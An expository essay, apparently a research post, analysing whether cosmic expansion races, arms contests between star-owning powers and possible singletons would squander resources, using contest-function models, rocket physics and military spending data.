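Going from the first row to the second takes another 90 kilograms and saves about 101,000 years, while going from the third to the fourth takes another 9 tonnes and saves 900 years. Actual engines would need much more mass. A probe that used a fusion rocket to brake from 87 percent of light speed would have to start out weighing about 64,000 times as much as its payload, although it might avoid this by braking with a magnetic sail.

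Dust imposes another limit. At these speeds a grain hits like a bomb, and Sandberg assumes that a probe cannot survive an impact with more energy than the bonds that hold the probe together. For a probe of mass m and a grain of mass d, this gives

v ≤ c√(1 − 1/(1 + km/(dc²))²),

where k is the binding energy per kilogram, about 66 million joules for diamond. If the grain weighs 2.5 micrograms, a 30-gram probe must stay below 13 percent of light speed, while a 10-kilogram probe can reach 97 percent. Typical interstellar grains are millions of times lighter and hardly matter. But a probe on a long journey has to survive the largest grain it meets, and astronomers aren't sure how common the heavy ones are.

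Close to the speed of light, doubling a probe's mass cuts the gap between its speed and light speed to about a quarter, so a racer could keep gaining speed by adding heavier shielding. Heating from thin interstellar gas would limit this. Sandberg estimates that a cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7 percent of light speed, while a thin rod of the same length could reach about 99.995 percent before getting that hot.

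### Gathering resources before the long flight

A racer can also become faster by settling nearby stars first. Sandberg imagines two groups heading for a destination 200 light years away. One has 80 percent of a solar system's resources and sets off directly at 83 percent of light speed, arriving after 240 years. The other can reach only 55 percent of light speed and would take 361 years. If it first gathers energy from nearby stars and then heads for the destination, it can arrive after 214 years. It wins only if it gathers for at least 7 years and no more than 40, after which its rival's lead is too great.

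The richer group loses only because it neglected to do the same. The example also assumes that settlers can use a star's resources as soon as they arrive. If this takes 40 years, as Sandberg and Armstrong estimated, the poorer group can't win a race of 200 light years, because even a ship at the speed of light would make the trip only 40 years faster than its rival. In a race of 2 million light years, the delay would hardly matter.

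Gathering resources before spending them uses up little of the territory at stake. At the density of stars in the example, 40 years of expansion at 55 percent of light speed would cover about 180 of the roughly 130,000 solar systems within 200 light years.

For larger races the fraction is even smaller. By Sandberg's method, launchers could use the mass of one solar system to send about 54,000 tonnes of probes towards each of 10^22 stars at 96 percent of light speed. (His own figure is 5,400 tonnes, apparently because of a power-of-ten error.) Accelerating probes of the same mass to the highest speed he considers would take 100 million times as much energy as sending them at 87 percent of light speed. But volume grows with the cube of distance, so the launchers would have to collect resources from a region only 464 times as wide. This comparison excludes the extra fuel a faster probe needs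 for braking.

Sandberg concludes that powering even a very fast expansion would use only a tiny part of the resources the expanders could reach. If so, Shulman's Eudaimonians could match the Locusts' speed and still have nearly everything left for good lives.

Sandberg allows two exceptions, both involving very large numbers of probes. On a dangerous route, a civilization may have to send many spares for one to arrive, and the number rises exponentially with distance. Rivals might also keep launching after their probes have reached top speed. Until then, a richer group that starts from the same place at the same time can outrun a poorer one by giving the same probes more energy. At top speed, neither can outrun the other, so each sends extra probes in the hope that one will arrive first or that the rival's will fail. Sandberg also warns that rivals who expand without good ground rules could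 still waste a great deal through early conflict.

### A contest in which both sides burn half

Dai and Greenblatt disagreed about whether launching more probes would keep bringing benefits. Greenblatt's impression, which he said he hadn't looked into seriously, was that a civilization could send an enormous number of probes at nearly top speed with a very small fraction of its resources, so burning more wouldn't help. Dai replied with text from a language model, according to which Hanson's scenario was physically accurate because going faster takes more and more energy.

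Another commenter found this far too vague, arguing that going from 99.99 to 99.999 percent of light speed gains very little, and that most of the mass racers might burn lies between their starting point and the furthest galaxies. By the time colonies there had slowed down and begun to gather energy, the frontier would probably be far ahead. Dai agreed that the text hadn't settled the question. He suggested that colonists could instead burn resources on more ships, including warships and escorts.

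He illustrated his view with a game. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second galaxy of the same size. If A burns an amount a of its resources in the competition and B burns b, A finishes with

U = (0.5 − a) + a/(a + b).

The term in brackets is how much of the old galaxy A keeps. The other term is a contest function, which determines each rival's share of the prize from how much each puts into the struggle. Here, a player that puts in twice as much as its rival gets twice as much of the new galaxy.

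Each extra unit that A burns adds to its share at the rate b/(a + b)², so A stops when this rate falls to 1, because beyond that point it would burn more than it gained. Since B faces the same choice, a equals b, and the rate becomes 1/(4a), which is 1 when a is 0.25. Each player burns half of what it owned, wins half of the new galaxy and finishes with 0.75. If they had split the new galaxy peacefully, each would have had 1. But a player that burned nothing while its rival burned 0.25 would finish with only 0.5.

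The total burned rises with the number of players. Suppose N players share the first galaxy equally and compete for a prize of size V. Each burns V(N − 1)/N², if it has that much, so together they burn V(N − 1)/N. Ten players competing for a second galaxy burn nine tenths of a galaxy and finish with 1.1 galaxies between them, instead of the 2 they would have if they burned nothing. A very large number of players would together end up with hardly more than they had at the start.

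The size of the prize also matters. In the table, two players start with half a galaxy each, as in Dai's game.

| Size of the prize, in galaxies | Burned by both players together | Share of old and new resources burned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.5 percent |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 5 percent |
| 1 | 0.5 | 25 percent |
| 2 | 1 | 33 percent |
| 10 | 1 | 9 percent |
| 100 | 1 | 1 percent |

Players burn little to win a small prize, so the waste shrinks as the unclaimed resources run out. For a prize of two galaxies or more, the players burn everything they own, but this is a small part of the total if the prize is very large. Dai's example of equal galaxies is therefore close to the worst case for two players.

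The number of hops also affects how much a race uses up. When one solar system launches probes directly to a whole galaxy, the resources to be won are billions of times greater than those the racers can use up. In a race from star to star, each colony spends its resources to win about the same amount at the next star, and its successors then do the same.

### Whether another probe still buys a larger share

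Dai's result depends on the assumption that extra spending always increases a side's share, even when probes are near their top speed. Suppose instead that each side needs to spend only a thousandth of a galaxy to send a good probe to every star, and that spending more doesn't change an even split. Neither side then has a reason to spend more, so each finishes with 0.999 of a galaxy.

Probes that take few resources to build don't guarantee this on their own. Suppose the probes all travel at the same top speed, small random delays decide which arrives first, and the first to arrive keeps the star. If A sends two million probes and B sends one million, A has a two-thirds chance of getting the star, as in Dai's contest function. Each side will then use up a quarter of a galaxy's worth of resources regardless of how much each probe takes, because if a probe takes half as much, each side will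 send twice as many. Greenblatt is right only if extra probes stop improving the odds.

If random delays usually differ by no more than ten years, a probe that leaves a century after the others has almost no chance of winning. Racers would then use up only the resources they could turn into probes within a few years of the first launch. For comparison, the Sun radiates less than a trillionth of the energy contained in its mass in ten years.

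The participant who seems to be Ord used to think that an uncoordinated settlement of the galaxy would probably squander most of its resources, but he now puts the chance at about 30 percent. His reasons were that a star is hard to use up quickly, that further speed brings small gains and requires shielding, and that colonists could likely reach every star in the galaxy in one or two hops. He was less sure about travel between galaxies.

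Dai's case is stronger there. He suggested that colonists might turn a star's matter directly into energy, for example by using the radiation from small black holes. Suppose they can do this quickly, and that the longest practical voyage is about ten times the usual distance between neighbouring galaxies. Colonies along the way would have the means and a reason to use up their own galaxies to reach the next ones within range.

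Nobody knows how to extract energy from a star in this way, and Sandberg doesn't assume such a short limit on voyages. On present evidence, racers seem more likely to leave most resources unburned, at least within a single galaxy. But if a probe that arrives second can fight for the star, both sides have a reason to keep sending ships after the first one lands.

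## The cost of defending what has been claimed

The treadmill argument still applies when every star has an owner and growth has stopped. An owner that spends its whole income on what it values could lose its star to a neighbour that builds a fleet. Each owner then needs arms because the others have them, and none can safely be the first to disarm.

How much defence leaves to spend depends on what weapons can do. In 1954 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo modelled the choice between producing things and taking them from others, but few economists pursued the subject until Jack Hirshleifer and others returned to it in the late 1980s.

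### Guns, butter and the number of rivals

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, solve the standard model for two rivals, and Hausken (2005), in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, states it for any number. Each of N rivals has resources R. Rival i turns an amount G_i into arms and the rest into output, and then all of them fight over the whole output, including what they produced themselves. Rival i can expect to end up with

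V_i = [G_i^m / (G_1^m + … + G_N^m)] × [(R − G_1) + … + (R − G_N)].

The first bracket is a contest function like the one in Dai's game, with an exponent m that measures how decisive arms are. Dai's players competed for unclaimed territory, which runs out, while these rivals compete for everything that any of them produces. If they all know how a war would turn out, they may divide the output in the same proportions without fighting one, but they still need the arms to back their claims.

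Suppose every rival holds the same amount of arms, G. One more unit raises a rival's fraction of the output by m(N − 1)/(N²G), and since total output is N(R − G), the rival gains m(N − 1)(R − G)/(NG). The extra unit also lowers total output by 1, of which the rival would have received 1/N. It stops arming when the gain equals the loss, so m(N − 1)(R − G) = G, and the fraction of resources that goes into arms is

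G/R = m(N − 1) / (1 + m(N − 1)).

If m, the decisiveness of the contest, is 1, two rivals each put half of their resources into arms, and ten rivals each put in nine tenths. If m is 0.05, two rivals each put in about 5 percent. The table also covers larger numbers of rivals and an even less decisive contest.

| Decisiveness (m) | 2 rivals | 10 rivals | 100 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percent | 90 percent | 99 percent |
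| 0.05 | 5 percent | 31 percent | 83 percent |
| 0.005 | 0.5 percent | 4 percent | 33 percent |

When m is 1, each rival has R/N left after arming, so all of them together can spend only as much as one of them owned. Less decisive arms don't help much if there are enough rivals. But in the model every rival can fight every other, while in space an owner would mostly have to worry about rivals close enough to attack. If a single owner holds an isolated cluster of galaxies, N is 1 and the owner needs no arms against outsiders.

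In Hausken's version of the model, cheaper weapons do not change the fraction spent on arms, because rivals buy twice as many when the price halves. A new kind of fortress therefore reduces this fraction only if it helps defenders more than the same technology helps attackers.

In this model, the poorer side can end up with as much as the richer one. If m is 1 and the two rivals own 120 and 80, each puts 50 into arms and ends up with 50. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. It arises because the poorer side has less to lose by cutting its own production and more of its rival's output to win. With m at 1, the result holds as long as the poorer side owns more than a third of what the richer one does, although Garfinkel and Skaperdas warn that it may fail under other assumptions about production. An owner whose share has shrunk somewhat is therefore less helpless than the treadmill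 argument implies, and a rich owner has to guard against small neighbours as well as large ones.

*Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) points out that in such models an agent's reward can fall as its productivity rises, because it gives up more output for each weapon it makes. If m is 1 and one rival produces four times as much from the same resources, the less productive one will hold twice as many arms and take two thirds of the total. This assumes that both sides want the same output, whereas a locust wants the energy that happy people live on but has no use for the people.

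### What makes arms less decisive

The odds that one rival beats another equal the ratio of their arms, raised to the power m. When m is 1, a side with twice its enemy's arms has odds of two to one. When m is 0.05, doubling its arms raises an evenly matched side's chance of winning only from 50 to 51 percent, and a side with a millionth of its enemy's arms would still win one time in three. The exponent is small when luck matters much more than arms. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a derivation in which each side's performance is its stock of arms multiplied by a random factor, and m shrinks as that factor gets noisier.

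Few wars look like a lottery between a battleship and a rowing boat, so m at 0.05 seems a strange description of a safe world. A better one may be that holders have an advantage over attackers. Suppose each of two rivals uses the same arms to protect its own output and to attack the other's, that m is 1, and that a holder facing an equally armed attacker keeps a fraction h of what it holds. Each then puts

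2(1 − h) / (1 + 2(1 − h))

of its resources into arms. This comes to half when h is 0.5, 17 percent when h is 0.9, and about 5 percent when h is 0.975. A large defensive advantage therefore saves as much as a very indecisive contest would. Writers on international relations call such a situation defence-dominant.

The model may also make disarmament look harder than it is, because the outcome depends on the ratio of the two sides' arms. If nobody had any weapons, the first rival to make a single gun would take everything, so universal disarmament could never last. In another version, the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' arms, and an unarmed side has a reasonable chance against a lightly armed one. If a rival that turned all its resources into arms would raise its chance against an unarmed neighbour from 50 percent to no more than 73 percent, neither side gains by arming.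 *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) finds that a contest of this type has exactly one equilibrium, which can be peace, submission, insurgency or war.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate these functions from real conflicts. The figures of 50, 90 and 5 percent therefore illustrate how the burden depends on m and N, but don't predict its size for any particular world.

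### Why patience can lead to war

An armed peace may not last even if it takes few resources to maintain. Garfinkel and Skaperdas argue that patience can lead agents to go to war, even though they care about what it would destroy, because a victory now can weaken a rival for good and remove the need to arm against it later.

Take two equal rivals with incomes of 100 a year. If m is 1, each spends 50 on arms and has 50 left. Suppose a war would destroy ten years of output, after which the winner would own everything and need no arms. Each rival has an even chance of ending up with an income of 200 or nothing, so its average income after the war would be 100. Counting all years equally, the war breaks even after 20 years. If m is 0.05, each rival has about 95 a year left without a war, and the war takes about 210 years to break even. No king would live that long, but it is a short time compared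 with how long an owner of stars could draw income from them.

The calculation assumes that the rivals don't mind risk. An owner that would much rather keep half of everything than gamble on all or nothing would keep the peace. So would any owner in the second pair if war permanently ruined more than 5 percent of the resources. But the models of saving suggested that the survivors of a long competition would be unusually patient, which would make peace harder to keep.

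### Why stars might be easy to hold

Most writers who expect a good outcome think defence has a large advantage in space. Hanson's 2008 model assumes this advantage, so it offers no independent evidence for it.

The commenter on Carlsmith's talk who put the chance that defence takes few resources at 80 percent reasoned that distances are long and fast travel takes a lot of energy. Whoever arrives first can therefore build up defences while an attacker is still on the way, and the attacker has to send far more than the defender uses. The rocket figures for a race support this, since an attacker needs at least 10 kilograms of mass to deliver each kilogram at 90 percent of light speed, while the defender's weapons are already in place and have a star to power them.

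Sandberg adds that defenders could destroy what they cannot keep. If a civilization can wreck its machines and scatter its fuel before invaders land, the invaders will have spent their resources for little gain. The threat is useful only if attackers believe it, but one that a purpose-built machine would carry out is more credible than one that depends on a person. This kind of defence also takes few weapons, because it reduces what attackers can gain and doesn't require defeating them.

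In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill writes that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. They might sell or give some away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one. Under a "finders keepers" rule, whoever was most powerful when settlement began would keep that power permanently, and an auction would do the same for whoever was richest. Owners this secure could spend nearly all their income on things other than defence, whatever their neighbours did. MacAskill calls such lasting ownership plausible but does not calculate how the resources needed for attack compare with those needed for defence.

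### Weapons that destroy without capturing

These arguments are mostly about conquest. An attacker that only wants to destroy a target doesn't have to stop there, which saves most of the fuel. With perfect engines, a missile at 90 percent of light speed uses about 2.3 kilograms of mass for each kilogram that arrives, compared with 10 for a payload that brakes. At 99.9 percent, the missile uses 22 kilograms and the braking payload uses a tonne. Each kilogram arriving at 90 percent of light speed would carry the energy of 28 million tonnes of TNT.

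Defenders would also have little warning. A missile launched from 10 light years away at 99.9 percent of light speed arrives less than four days after the light from its launch. But at that speed, hitting dust that the defenders have spread in its path could destroy it.

A target can protect itself by moving. An attacker 10 light years away sees it as it was 10 years ago, and a missile takes at least another 10 years to arrive. If a free-floating habitat changed its velocity by 1 metre per second in a random direction, after 20 years it would be about 630,000 kilometres from where the attacker expected it, and a missile that couldn't steer would miss. But a star can't dodge, and neither can a vast structure built around one, which another participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's talk raised as a major counterargument. If the most efficient ways of using a star are hard to defend, owners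 may have to settle for less efficient ones, and the lost output is a cost of defence even though it isn't military spending.

Destroying a neighbour's star raises the attacker's share of the remaining resources but adds nothing to what it owns, so an expander has a reason to do it only if it fears the neighbour or cares about rank. The attacker would also risk retaliation, perhaps from survivors in other systems whom it couldn't find.

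Some possible weapons would destroy much more than one target. The participants mentioned setting off supernovae, collapsing stars into black holes, and triggering vacuum decay. Vacuum decay depends on a conjecture in physics that empty space may not be in its lowest energy state. If it isn't, a violent enough event might create a bubble of the lower state, which would grow at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The commenter who thought defence would take few resources also gave a chance of about 40 percent that someone could eventually trigger vacuum decay, based on the views of the best-informed people the commenter had heard from. No published estimate supports this figure.

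Weapons could not stop such a bubble once it had started. It could travel no farther than a probe could, so clusters that cosmic expansion had already carried out of reach of its origin would be safe. Owners within its range could protect themselves only by preventing anyone from ever trying to start one.

Vacuum decay gives nobody any resources, so the commenter treats it as a separate danger and still calls ordinary conflict in space defence-dominant. That seems a fair use of the term, but an owner who plans to wait still has reason to worry. Another participant described a motive for causing vacuum decay other than extortion, and the commenter agreed that this was possible in principle. Suppose an agent wants to use its stars quickly and its neighbours want to use theirs slowly. If the impatient agent starts a bubble of vacuum decay in its own territory, the surrounding region will last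 only a short time and be worth much less to the patient neighbours, who may then stop fighting over it.

### Subversion and new technology

MacAskill's probes, like Shulman's, would await further instructions, so an enemy that could forge these could take territory without invading it. It could also try to convert the inhabitants. The contest function applies here too, since Skaperdas and Vaidya use the same formula for lawsuits and lobbying, in which the prize goes to whoever persuades the judge or official. They add a term for how far that person already leans towards one side. An invasion takes more resources the further it has to travel, but sending a message to a near star takes nearly the same resources as sending one to a slightly further star.

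MacAskill expects advanced technology to help rulers defend what they have claimed. They could store copies of a trusted AI's original settings in many places and use them to check its successors, and they could design citizens who would never want to rebel. Both methods work better against drift and revolt than against an intruder who gains access to the original settings. The second also raises the question of whether anything such citizens enjoyed would be worth defending.

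Defensive advantages have also tended to disappear. Castles and trenches each favoured defenders until attackers found ways around them, as Forethought acknowledges. MacAskill answers that inventions must eventually run out, and that whatever balance between attack and defence exists then will be permanent. This seems right if technology does finish, but owners must first survive every earlier change in the balance. If the chance that attackers gain a decisive advantage is one in a million per century, an owner has about a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 million years without this happening, and less than a one in 20,000 chance of getting through a billion.

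A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the essay, asked what would happen if several immortal powers with conflicting values battled for ever. The reader expected natural selection to continue among them, leaving the future no more settled than the evolution of life on Earth. If defence is strong enough, the battles change nothing and selection has nothing to act on. The objection therefore depends on whether defence ever gains a complete advantage, which nobody can yet work out from known physics.

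### What states spend on arms

For centuries, states have been in roughly the situation this model describes, with no authority above them that can enforce agreements. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026), the world spent $2,887 billion on its militaries in 2025. That was 6.9 percent of government spending and 2.5 percent of world output, up from 2.2 percent of output in 2016. The United States spent 3.1 percent of its output and China an estimated 1.7 percent. If there were only two equal rivals, spending 2.5 percent of output would correspond to an m of about 0.026.

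Countries at war or close to it devote a much larger share of their output to the military. Ukraine devoted an estimated 40 percent in 2025, close to the 50 percent in the model with two rivals and decisive arms. Russia, with a much larger economy, devoted 7.5 percent. Ukraine, the weaker side, devoted the larger share, as the paradox of power implies, although it had foreign help and spent less than half as much in dollars.

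War took a much larger share of state budgets in early modern Europe than it does today. In the major wars of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, governments commonly put three quarters or more of their spending into armies, navies and debts from earlier wars. In 2025 Russia put 20 percent of its government spending into its military, the highest share SIPRI has recorded for it. The difference is smaller when war spending is measured as a share of economic output. Early modern governments rarely collected more than a fifth of output in taxes, so their wars would usually have taken less than about 15 percent of it. But most people then lived near subsistence, so a tax of that size took a large part of what they could spare.

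Military budgets also leave out much of the cost of conflict. Skaperdas and Vaidya note that official figures may omit intelligence work and the long-term care of veterans, and never include what wars destroy. They cite an estimate by Blomberg and Hess (2012) that, across a large sample of countries over thirty years, conflict of all kinds cost an average of 8 percent of consumption, and about half of consumption in many poor countries. Much of this damage came from civil wars and other violence within states, so an owner with secure borders could still lose a lot to conflict at home.

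Military spending today is low enough to leave most output for other uses, which is evidence against the view that armed rivalry always consumes the surplus. It's less clear how far this example applies elsewhere, because states today also have alliances, trade and some respect for borders, and the largest powers deter each other with nuclear weapons, which can destroy territory but not capture it. Those weapons have probably made conquest less attractive and may have held down spending on other arms, but they also create a continuing risk of catastrophe, and even a small risk each century would add up to a large one over a billion years.

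### Agreements to disarm

When m is 1, two equal rivals could each double what they have to spend by giving up their arms. They don't, because either could cheat and no court could stop it. MacAskill thinks AI might make such an agreement enforceable. Two countries could build all their military and police systems to obey a treaty, and each could inspect the other's systems to check that they do. This requires people to understand an AI's inner workings well enough to be sure what it will do, and a hidden factory on either side would defeat it.

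Rivals can also devote fewer resources to arms by forming groups. Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that stable groups tend to reduce the total effort put into conflict, even though members quarrel over how to divide what they win. A single group that included everyone would avoid fights between groups, but settling disputes inside it would also take resources, so it isn't generally the most efficient arrangement.

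Without any agreement, the worst cases in the table probably wouldn't last. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer 1995) concludes that rivals can coexist without a ruler only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone's income stays above what they need to survive. Ten rivals who put nine tenths of their resources into arms may well fail both conditions. Some would then collapse or submit to a stronger neighbour, and the rest would need fewer arms as their number fell, perhaps to one.

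## Whether a single power without rivals would spend

A power with no rivals holds all the resources however much it spends, so the treadmill argument doesn't apply to it. How fast it spends while its economy is growing depends on its patience. Suppose investment always earns the same return, and the power gets equal value from every doubling of its yearly spending. Its best plan is then to spend a fraction of its wealth each year equal to its discount rate. At a discount rate of 0.1 percent, it spends a thousandth of its wealth each year. By the time its wealth has grown a millionfold, one year's spending is a thousand times everything it started with. (At a discount rate of zero it would keep putting off spending, but that problem has nothing to do with rivals.)

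Having no rivals makes it safe for a power to spend its resources but doesn't improve its aims, so it might spend badly. An emperor who turns galaxies into statues of himself is still spending, because he values the statues for their own sake.

### Rulers, treaties and shared codes

Bostrom (2005) adds in *What is a Singleton?* that a singleton can prevent threats to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine could do this.

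A singleton can exist without a ruler. Bostrom suggests that a moral code could create one if its followers favoured one another and could detect cheats. Suppose keeping the code costs a trader 3 percent of her income, while the better deals that followers give one another would add 10 percent if everybody followed it, and proportionally less if fewer did. Joining pays once more than 30 percent of traders have joined, and the rest then join out of self-interest. A treaty could also create a singleton if its members built an enforcement system that none of them could evade or leave. Assadi lists world government and coordination among many powers separately but admits that the boundary is fuzzy. For example, he isn't sure whether the United States was one state or several under the Articles of Confederation.

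In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom explained why such coordination might be necessary. People may enjoy dancing, jokes and art partly because doing them well once signalled health and intelligence. If future minds could prove their abilities with less effort, those that only worked would outcompete those that still spent time on such things, and a community that refused to change would just shrink. Bostrom concluded that under certain conditions the only remedy is a global policy that changes which traits succeed.

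For example, if minds that never rest earn 110 and minds that play earn 100, a tax of 10 on the tireless ones removes their advantage. The tax works only if nobody can move beyond its reach, so the taxing authority has to be a singleton.

### What a singleton might hold back

A power that seems to have no rivals can't be sure that it is a singleton. Under Bostrom's definition, it isn't one if an alien civilization is within reach, and that civilization might not be visible yet. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) examine how long an institution run by machines could last. They think aliens are the most likely to disrupt it, since they could already be more powerful than the institution at first contact.

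A power worried about aliens could wait to build weapons until it sees another civilization expanding, provided it has kept the materials. If a civilization a billion light years away starts expanding at 99 percent of light speed, its ships arrive about 10 million years after the first light from its expansion, which leaves the defender time to arm. If the defender's territory has a radius of 285 million light years, as in the earlier example of neighbouring civilizations, reserving everything within a million light years of the border would set aside about 1 percent of the volume. The share could be much larger if distance protects defenders poorly. In the conflict model with decisive weapons, two equal rivals each put half of their resources into arms. The need for defence would end once cosmic expansion had carried every possible attacker out of range.

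A single power would also face a threat from rebels within its own territory. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution could build loyal machines that far outnumber everyone else, and that watching people closely enough would then take few resources. It might only have to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival institution or leaving to settle empty space. They don't estimate what share of its resources this would take. If one guard could watch a hundred potential rebels and used as many resources as one of them, guarding would take about 1 percent of all resources. If there were no single power and ten factions could each fight for control of everything, they might put nine tenths of all resources into arms.

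Uncertainty about successors can also make a ruler spend sooner, for example on a palace. A ruler with a 1 percent chance each year of losing power to someone with different aims should discount the future by at least 1 percent a year, because whatever he saves may fund someone else's project. He might instead invest in making his rule last, such as by expanding his secret police.

A careful power would also keep reserves against unforeseen disasters. Suppose it hides copies of its records and machinery in separate places, and each copy has a 10 percent chance of failing in a disaster. If the copies fail independently, the chance of losing all of them is one in a million with six copies and one in 10 billion with ten. If each copy takes a thousandth of the power's resources, ten take only 1 percent, and an eleventh adds very little safety. A bubble of vacuum decay could destroy every copy,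 but a larger reserve wouldn't help against that.

The reserve might be much larger if the power's wants are easy to satisfy. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that if extra resources add less and less to what a rich society values, it gives up little by investing in stability. Suppose each doubling of spending adds the same value, and the power has doubled its spending a hundred times. If it puts half of its resources into reserve, it gives up one of those hundred doublings. Everyone could therefore live almost as well with half the universe idle as with all of it in use.

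A power might also wait because it doesn't yet know what is worth doing. By Ord's figures, each year it delays launching probes loses it about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies. If its present plan would achieve half of the possible value, and every thousand years of thought halved the shortfall, it should think for about 21,000 years and lose about four millionths of the galaxies. If each halving took a million years instead, it should think for about 11 million years and lose 0.2 percent. It would lose more by waiting if other civilizations were nearby, and less if it could launch probes first and send them instructions later, as Shulman proposed.

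These figures depend on an invented rate of learning, but they suggest that even a long period of reflection would use up little of what a lone power could reach. People wouldn't have to live poorly while they reflect, and reflection may require some spending, since people find out what they value partly by trying things.

A habit of accumulating is harder to limit, and it could absorb all the resources. If the wish to spend disappeared during a long race, like the unused instruction in a faulty probe, ending the race wouldn't bring it back. A singleton that hoards also has no competitor to replace it, whereas a firm that hoards cash may lose out to one that doesn't.

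How strong these habits are probably depends on when the singleton forms. People who made a treaty while they still enjoyed music would start with different aims from the winner of a million-year race. A power could also guard against the problem by consulting stored copies of old minds, much as MacAskill would use them to check their successors. Finnveden and colleagues suggest describing the situation to several copies in different ways and having them discuss it. A mind from before the race could then ask why nobody had started spending. Its objection would matter only if its successors had agreed to obey it, and a power that had come to value growth for its own sake might not want to restart that mind.

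### How such an order could form

Bostrom thinks Earth-originating life will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. He extrapolates from the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, which then created international institutions. Better surveillance and lie detection might support this trend, while cryptography might make central control harder. Assadi accepts that the trend is evidence but points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since for most of history nobody had the technology to govern a planet.

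A country could become the single power by conquering the others after its economy suddenly outgrew theirs. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 percent of world output to about 15 percent, and he suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 percent to, say, 95 percent. But if its output grew relative to everyone else's by the same factor as Britain's did, it would reach only about 76 percent. Even at 95 percent, it might not be able to conquer the rest, because nuclear weapons can give a small economy a lot of influence.

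Agreement is the other main route, and people sometimes reach it without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered places. They drew lots for a starting place and moved along by one each day, so everyone got a turn at the good spots. The fishers monitored and enforced the system themselves.

States find this harder because an agreement can change who is stronger. Suppose two countries agree that one would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and divide the disputed territory accordingly. The favoured country may then use its new territory to demand more. To guard against this, it could put money in escrow that it would forfeit if it broke its word, or the two could rely on treaty-enforcing machines like those MacAskill describes.

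A 2015 programming contest asked contestants to write software that appeared to check nuclear warheads honestly but secretly passed fakes. The winning program changed how much data it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material counted as a weapon. A country using it could have cheated by taking credit for dismantling warheads it had kept. Assadi therefore thinks it is premature to be confident that future technology will favour openness over deception.

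He offers a formula for people who want to put numbers on all this. The probability of an unchosen, evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage),

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions have failed to appear. Someone who gives each a value of 50 percent gets at least 12.5 percent. To get the bound below 1 percent with three equal values, she would have to be more than 78 percent confident of each remedy, even after the earlier ones had failed. The formula assumes that nothing else could prevent an evolutionary future.

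### Whether it could last

Assadi points out that a singleton that collapsed after a million years would have governed for only a small fraction of the time that life on Earth has left. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a singleton must keep its yearly chance of collapse below about seven in 10 million. To have an even chance of lasting a trillion years, it must keep that yearly chance below about seven in 10 trillion.

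No human government has come close to either figure, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that the causes of past collapses might not apply to machines. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, and a world government would have no foreign enemies on Earth. Machines that don't have to die would not need successors. Soldiers sometimes join revolts, but an institution could instead rely on machines built to share its goals. New inventions may still favour new values, though a power that already controlled almost everything could probably survive a small disadvantage.

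The plan depends on building machines whose goals people can set reliably, which nobody yet knows how to do. Finnveden and colleagues think a solution is achievable with enough time and effort, but they are less sure that they have found every way goals could change. Human values seem to be mixed up with habits and ways of thinking, and if the same is true of machines, learning new facts might change their goals. Leaving aside interference by aliens, they still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky listed such permanence among the weakest parts of his argument that this century might settle the far future.

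A society could also become permanently stable without anyone planning all of it. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that a small, fixed chance of entering a permanently stable state adds up over time. If the chance is one in 10,000 each year, a society has a 99 percent chance of having entered such a state after 50,000 years. This argument works only if some of these states really are permanent. The permanent state also need not be a singleton, since many groups could scatter into space and make a common government permanently impossible.

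### Why a central power might forbid settlement

A singleton may prevent that scattering by keeping everyone at home. Hanson, in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, expects our descendants to create a strong world government to manage problems such as overpopulation, economic competition and drifting values. Independent colonies could undo its work by letting their populations grow rapidly or by outcompeting industries at home, and they would lower the central rulers' status. So a ban on interstellar settlement beyond some manageable distance may look attractive.

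The ban has to be strict because a single colony that escapes control could start an expansion that nobody can stop. If each colony has a one in a thousand chance of escaping, a government with a thousand colonies has a 63 percent chance of losing at least one. With 10,000 colonies, it is almost certain to lose one. Distance makes supervision harder, since colonists 25 light years away would wait 50 years for an answer from home.

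Crawford's *Brightening the Skies* discusses a different case against settlement, which Daniel Deudney makes in his book *Dark Skies* (2020). Deudney argues that expanding into space would create unacceptable risks to civilization, including wars between planets. A government could therefore ban settlement to protect its people as well as its own status.

A ban on leaving the Solar System could leave more resources unused than any other restriction. A power that stayed in the Solar System could spend everything it owned and still use only one of the 10^21 or more stars that Ord thinks are within reach. Hanson admits that the ban would put the civilization at a great disadvantage if it ever met an expanding one, but he doubts that the authorities would give much weight to a danger perhaps a billion years away.

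Machines might make the ban unnecessary. A colony run by minds that shared the government's goals and checked one another wouldn't need constant orders from home. Some failures would still be likely. If a power settled 20 billion galaxies and each had a one in a billion chance of going astray, about 20 would do so. Those galaxies could do far less damage after expansion than before it, because the galaxies around them would already be occupied and perhaps well defended.

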